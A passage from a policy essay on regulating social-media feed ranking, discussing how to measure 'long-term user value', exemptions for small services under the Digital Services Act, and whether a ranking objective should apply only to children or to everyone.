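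A more serious problem is that "long-term user value" is vague enough to describe almost any feed that people keep using. In Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, the researcher Jonathan Stray points out that engagement ranking is good for long-term retention, and that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. A company could therefore claim that its existing feed already provides long-term value. A law can prevent this by specifying the measure, including the survey question, how the auditor samples users and how large a fall counts as a breach. A precise measure is easier to game, so the regulator would have to revise it from time to time.

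Smaller services could not afford all this, and some would have too few users for a holdout. A service with 20,000 young users, split evenly between two groups, would need almost all of them to answer the survey to detect the two-point rise. Article 19 of the Digital Services Act exempts companies from the Article 28 duty if they have fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, unless the Commission has designated their platform as very large. A service too small for a holdout could still disclose its training targets and launch metrics at little cost.

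The invented video service illustrates the objection that a company could comply only on paper. Goldman expects platforms to answer even the surviving parts of AB 587 with "vague and unhelpful generalities". Arturo Béjar, a former child-safety leader at Meta who testified against the company, wants "effectiveness obligations" that produce substantially different results. For ranking, that would mean judging a company by its holdout results and launch decisions, whatever its formula contained. A company that honestly tries to improve a feed may still fail, so it would be fairer to penalise launches that went against the evidence than to fine every company that missed a target.

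### An objective for children or for everyone

A rule that covers only children depends on age assurance, because the company has to know whose feed to rank differently. The Meta settlement would help, since it gives the company a year to start distinguishing under-13s, teenagers and adults to specified standards of accuracy. The European rules are less helpful, because Article 28 does not oblige platforms to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor. A platform with poor age information could therefore apply the guidelines to only some of its young users.

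Errors in age checks reduce the benefit of a child-specific objective. Suppose the objective cuts the harmful items a teenager sees from 2 an hour to 0.5, but the company mistakes one teenager in five for an adult. The average for teenagers is then 0.8 an hour (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2). A milder change that lowered the rate to 0.8 for every user would reduce teenagers' average exposure just as much, and the company would not need to check anyone's age. The protection would also continue after a user turned 18, and the company would gain nothing by overestimating ages. Auditors would still need to know the ages of a sample of users to measure the effect on teenagers.

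The evidence for a different objective does not depend on age either. The research that the European Commission cites on recommender systems includes two studies of adults, Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter and Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X. The Commission encourages platforms to adopt its measures for all users, but Article 28 lets it require protection only for minors.

A rule for everyone would cost companies more and would interfere with adults who like their feeds as they are. A law could limit this interference by changing only the default. The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends that the default feed support long-term value for all users. Adults could then choose an engagement-ranked feed. If the law kept that option from minors, only people who asked for it would have to prove their age.
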